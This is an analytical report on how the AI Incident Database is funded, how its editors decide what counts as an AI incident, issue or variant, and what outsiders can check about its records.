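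There is still a good case for philanthropy. The AIID is free to everyone, including journalists, students and public agencies that would never buy risk management software, so its users have little reason to pay for it. It already has an editor, a working website and a large collection, so a modest grant could go straight into cataloguing. Donors in several countries would also make it less dependent on any one industry. McGregor was concerned about whether such money would last, which a multiyear grant would partly address.

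### Corporate sponsorship

McGregor would prefer to get steady funding from the governance, risk and compliance (GRC) industry, which sells companies tools and advice for managing legal and operational risk. These firms can use past incidents to show customers what they need to prevent. Some already pay to reach the database's audience. According to McGregor, companies' ads filled the first page of Google results for the site's address, and he invited those companies to sponsor the database directly.

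RAIC began sponsorship with a one-year trial for a limited number of "independent AI safety and compliance organizations." Trustible, which sells AI governance software to large companies, leads the group. RAIC offered sponsors direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to incident data, brand partnerships and unspecified "additional benefits," but did not publish a price. Since anyone can download the database for free, sponsors are paying mainly for faster and more reliable access, influence over development and association with a well-known public resource.

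Trustible described its side of the deal in an announcement that a technology blog republished. Trustible's customers keep an inventory of the AI systems they use. The company will show them AIID reports inside its software, match incidents to their inventories and alert them when a new incident involves one of their models or vendors. It will also do research with RAIC and publish the findings.

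One concern is that a sponsor could influence which incidents go into the database. GRC firms benefit when AI looks risky, because fear of incidents helps sell their products. They also have customers who build or use AI and would rather not appear in the database. McGregor said in the announcement that Trustible's use of incidents helps answer the question of "why spend money on AI governance?"

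Trustible promised to have "no role in RAIC's editorial decisions" and not to influence which incidents RAIC logs or how it evaluates them. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, said the database's credibility depends on RAIC keeping editorial control. This clear public commitment addresses the most serious form of the worry, but it comes from the sponsor and covers only Trustible. RAIC's appeal did not set out an equivalent rule for every sponsor.

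The promise also leaves unclear what "direct input into the development of the database" means. A sponsor whose alerts depend on vendor names might ask RAIC to record vendors in more detail. That could help all users and would not change the verdict on any incident. But it would take up editors' and engineers' time, and a group without money, such as people harmed by an AI system, could not pay for the same chance to request features.

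Early access raises a smaller problem. If sponsors see incidents before the public does, their customers could prepare a response before journalists or victims know an entry exists. RAIC has not published how far in advance sponsors would see incidents. A few hours would hardly matter, but several weeks would conflict with the database's public purpose.

The restriction to "independent" safety and compliance organizations offers some protection because it appears to rule out large AI developers such as those on PAI's board. But RAIC did not define "independent", and a compliance firm may still depend on AI developers as customers or investors.

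By mid-2026, RAIC had said little publicly about the trial's results. In his June post about companies and governments, McGregor again asked readers to donate, but he named no new sponsors and didn't say how much the trial had raised. If the year-long trial began with the January appeal, it will end in early 2027.

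## How decisions about the database are made

The database's two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, make the editorial decisions, and Trustible promised to stay out of them. The editors also wrote the criteria they apply. The current version is the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, dated 1 October 2026. Its rules are defaults, so an editor may depart from them when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

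### From submission to entry

Anyone can submit a report by pasting in a link or filling out a longer form with the article's text, author and dates. Editors process full submissions before bare links, according to an undated test copy of the AI Incident Database's front page. The public can view the submissions through a tool on the database's *Apps and Summaries* page.

An editor searches for an existing entry on the same event and asks five questions about the submission:

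1. Did a specific event happen, or a traceable series of events?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system played a part, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the harm? Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come credibly close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
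5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The database defines near harm narrowly. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts because something outside the system prevented an injury. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. An invented legal citation becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. A chatbot outage isn't an incident, even if thousands of users complain, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

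The guide's own examples cover the four main outcomes:

| What the source describes | What the editor does |
|---|---|
| A collision involving an automated driving system | Creates a new incident |
| A regulator's notice about a robotaxi that had blocked an ambulance | Adds a report to the existing incident |
| A paper on a theoretical attack against a class of models | Files an issue, meaning a risk without a harmful event |
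| A leak of an AI program's employee data through ordinary access controls | Turns it down |

For each new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then tags the system, its developer, its user and whoever was harmed. Words such as "allegedly" mark disputed or unproven claims. An entry records a public allegation, not a finding that a company did anything wrong, so the standard of evidence is fairly low. One source can be enough, even a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

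### A borderline case

In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the election than to users who trusted it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the incident as an example of harm to society.

YouTube's recommendation system and its role are clear enough, but the harm is not. It is hard to say that a recommended video injured any particular viewer, and the alleged effect appears only across many users. The argument for including the incident depends on accepting that polarized political debate is itself a harm. The editors took this broader view and gave it an incident number. The decision was partly about values, so more facts about YouTube would not have settled it.

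Editors might classify the same submission differently today. In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no underlying events. An editor could still argue for keeping the submission as an incident, on the grounds that YouTube's algorithm was a specific deployment with traceable recommendations.

### Who decides what

The database uses adaptive criteria because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as AI, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. CSET's Zachary Arnold helped write the first version of the criteria, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed the main revision in 2022. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that the criteria were still changing constantly. The editors judge cases every week, so they can see where a rule fails, but nobody outside their team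 currently has a documented role in approving the rules.

Outside groups control the categories in the taxonomies they contribute, while RAIC decides which taxonomies to admit. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* included three in September 2026: CSET's, which describes harms; Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which describes technical causes; and the MIT AI Risk Repository's, which sorts incidents by type of risk. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) favors contributors with relevant expertise who will keep classifying new incidents, and it rules out political bias and product promotion. Under the policy, groups that commit to this continued work may also be invited to take part in decisions about the database. However, the policy appears on a test copy of the site, and the live site's footer did not link to it in 2026, so its formal status is uncertain.

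An organization that controls a taxonomy can also stop using it. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Those incidents are less than a fifth of the incident numbers in use by September 2026.

DSRI's engineers develop the software, but anyone can report a bug, request a feature or offer code through the project's public GitHub page. RAIC has also promised sponsors input into development. It has not published a procedure for choosing between these requests.

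The board has no documented role in individual entries, and Atherton and McGregor do not mention one in their guide. Directors do take part as individuals. Hall submits reports, and Frase co-wrote CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, which explains the framework behind CSET's taxonomy. The board supervises McGregor, so it could presumably press him about an entry, but there is no public record that it has.

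### Corrections and company responses

A company that objects to an entry has no formal way to appeal. The guide does not name anyone to hear complaints or set a deadline for answering them. The company can write to RAIC, but its complaint would probably reach the same two editors.

Editors can correct entries on their own initiative. For example, if later reporting shows that a forensic report was forged, they should revise the record to reflect the doubt. If nothing still supports the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the incident or remove it. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add a note explaining any change to what an incident covers. The site also has a public page of flagged reports that may contain problems.

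Organizations involved in an incident can give their side through a form announced in *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022). A good response covers what happened, why, how the organization has repaired the damage and how it will prevent a repeat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*. One example on that page comes from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping center in 2016. The company apologized and described the robot's sensors and safety record. RAIC published part of the statement and noted that it contained little about prevention.

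A response appears alongside the other reports and does not change what the incident covers. The page's other example is a Facebook statement about removing a network of fake accounts. Both examples read like announcements to the public, so they don't show whether companies use the form.

### The rule change of 2022

By late 2022 the database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria but seemed worth keeping. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed a way to handle these submissions in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

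At least nine of the waiting reports concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so they had no specific event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right to equal treatment. But the people running the checkpoints might have caused the same harms without the software, and the reports would then fail the causation test. Rejecting the reports would have left a serious risk out of the database.

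The proposal let editors file reports of harms that have not yet happened, or that nobody has detected, as "issues". Computer security experts likewise list software flaws without waiting for someone to exploit them. McGregor, Paeth and Lam thought the category could also help regulators, because a company could disclose a problem without first conceding that it was an incident, and officials could classify it later.

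If the checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people, writing a full entry for each would overwhelm the editors. They can instead record such events as variants of a known incident, which takes less work. A variant is a separate event involving the same system, with similar causes and harms. The proposal also included longer identifiers combining the database's name, the incident number and the variant number. These would let people cite a single variant and keep identifiers unique if other countries built their own databases.

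RAIC adopted most of this. Editors were publishing issue reports by May 2023, including one on a test of how quickly an AI system could crack passwords. The submission form now offers a choice between incident and issue, and the 2026 guide includes all three categories. Atherton and McGregor are more cautious about variants. They recommend linking two incidents as related instead if the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, and they let editors create a full incident when a variant would hide important differences.

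The database does not appear to have adopted the longer identifiers. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, still used single numbers, the newest being Incident 1697. The database also still uses the term "issues," although Paeth and colleagues planned in 2025 to align issues with what the OECD calls "hazards."

### What the editors find difficult

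For *Lessons for Editors*, Paeth and colleagues searched the database, which then held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, for incidents to which its rules were hard to apply. They also examined two taxonomies: CSET's, which covered 214 of the incidents, and GMF, which covered 188. (CSET reports nearly 300, possibly because some classifications were never published.) They found four overlapping kinds of difficulty.

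The dates of an incident can be hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors also had to decide whether to record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family, and they chose a single incident.

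Repeated events are difficult to handle even when each one is short. A translation tool can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and investigators sometimes group a dozen car crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart. Harm to society, as in the YouTube case, is difficult because the damage may not be visible in any one person's life.

The last difficulty is missing information. Editors work from news articles, lawsuits and other public documents, which often leave out how a system worked or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting would not fully solve this, because a company may have lost its logs or never kept them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

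The taxonomies partly address these problems. GMF separates known causes of failure from potential ones, so readers can see where an expert was guessing. CSET refined its definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement among the people applying its categories but could not eliminate it.

The paper is a useful account of hard cases by people who have handled them. But Paeth and colleagues did not count how many incidents fell into each group, so readers cannot tell how often editors face a difficult decision. They also did not test whether two editors working separately would make the same decision about the same submission.

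### Reliance on one editor

In May 2023 the database had at least four editors, two on staff and two volunteers, who decided together whether events were incidents. Atherton, Lam and colleagues wrote in *Editor’s Story* (2023) that half of the active editors had earned the position by submitting many good reports, and invited readers to do the same. The number of editors had fallen to two by 2026. In his slides at a NIST workshop that May, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor named only Atherton as the editing team.

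New incidents on the leaderboard are similarly concentrated. Atherton had 902, almost six times the anonymous total and nearly ten times Lam's. That was more than half of all incidents, judging by the incident numbers in use in September 2026.

The workload has also grown. The yearly count of incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That is about seven incidents a week in 2025, not counting rejected submissions, extra reports and updates to old entries.

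Having one main editor makes the entries more consistent. Atherton can apply the same threshold of harm and the same tags throughout, whereas CSET's experience suggests that the members of a larger group would disagree with each other even if they had good instructions. The detailed guide should also help a successor continue in the same way.

But consistent editing also repeats any mistaken judgment. Atherton submits most new incidents and is also the lead editor, so he probably approves many cases that he found himself. Under the guide, editors should seek review when they are unsure about a record, but a second person does not have to approve every new one. His search habits can also affect which kinds of incident seem common in the database. In September 2026, two of the five incidents displayed on the front page involved police officers who had used Flock Safety license plate readers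 to track women, and one of those cases dated from 2022. Whoever submitted them, a cluster like this may reflect what someone was researching that week more than any rise in abuse.

The cheapest safeguard would be to have a second editor independently judge a sample of submissions, including rejected ones. This would show how much the entries depend on Atherton's judgment and train someone who could take over from him.

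### What outsiders can check

RAIC releases the code under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and modify it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page. People can also download the complete database or query it through a public interface, so researchers who dislike the existing categories can apply their own without asking the editors. The taxonomy policy mentions a Creative Commons license, a standard license for sharing content, but does not specify the version.

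The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type of risk and severity of harm. Simon Mylius described the method in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, published by the AIID in April 2025. Claude Sonnet, a language model, summarizes and categorizes each incident, and rates the severity of the harms in response to a separate request. This makes it practical to apply a new taxonomy to the whole collection, which CSET's annotators never did with their harm taxonomy. Mylius developed the tool with the AIID, so it is not a fully independent check.

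Reclassifying the AIID's incidents can reveal bad labels, but the MIT tracker sends people with new cases back to the AIID, so it also lacks any incident the AIID's editors missed or rejected. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and may underrepresent harms to marginalized groups or inside private organizations. They advise researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates. Anyone who wanted to check how the editors select incidents could save copies of the public queue over several months and see which submissions never became entries.
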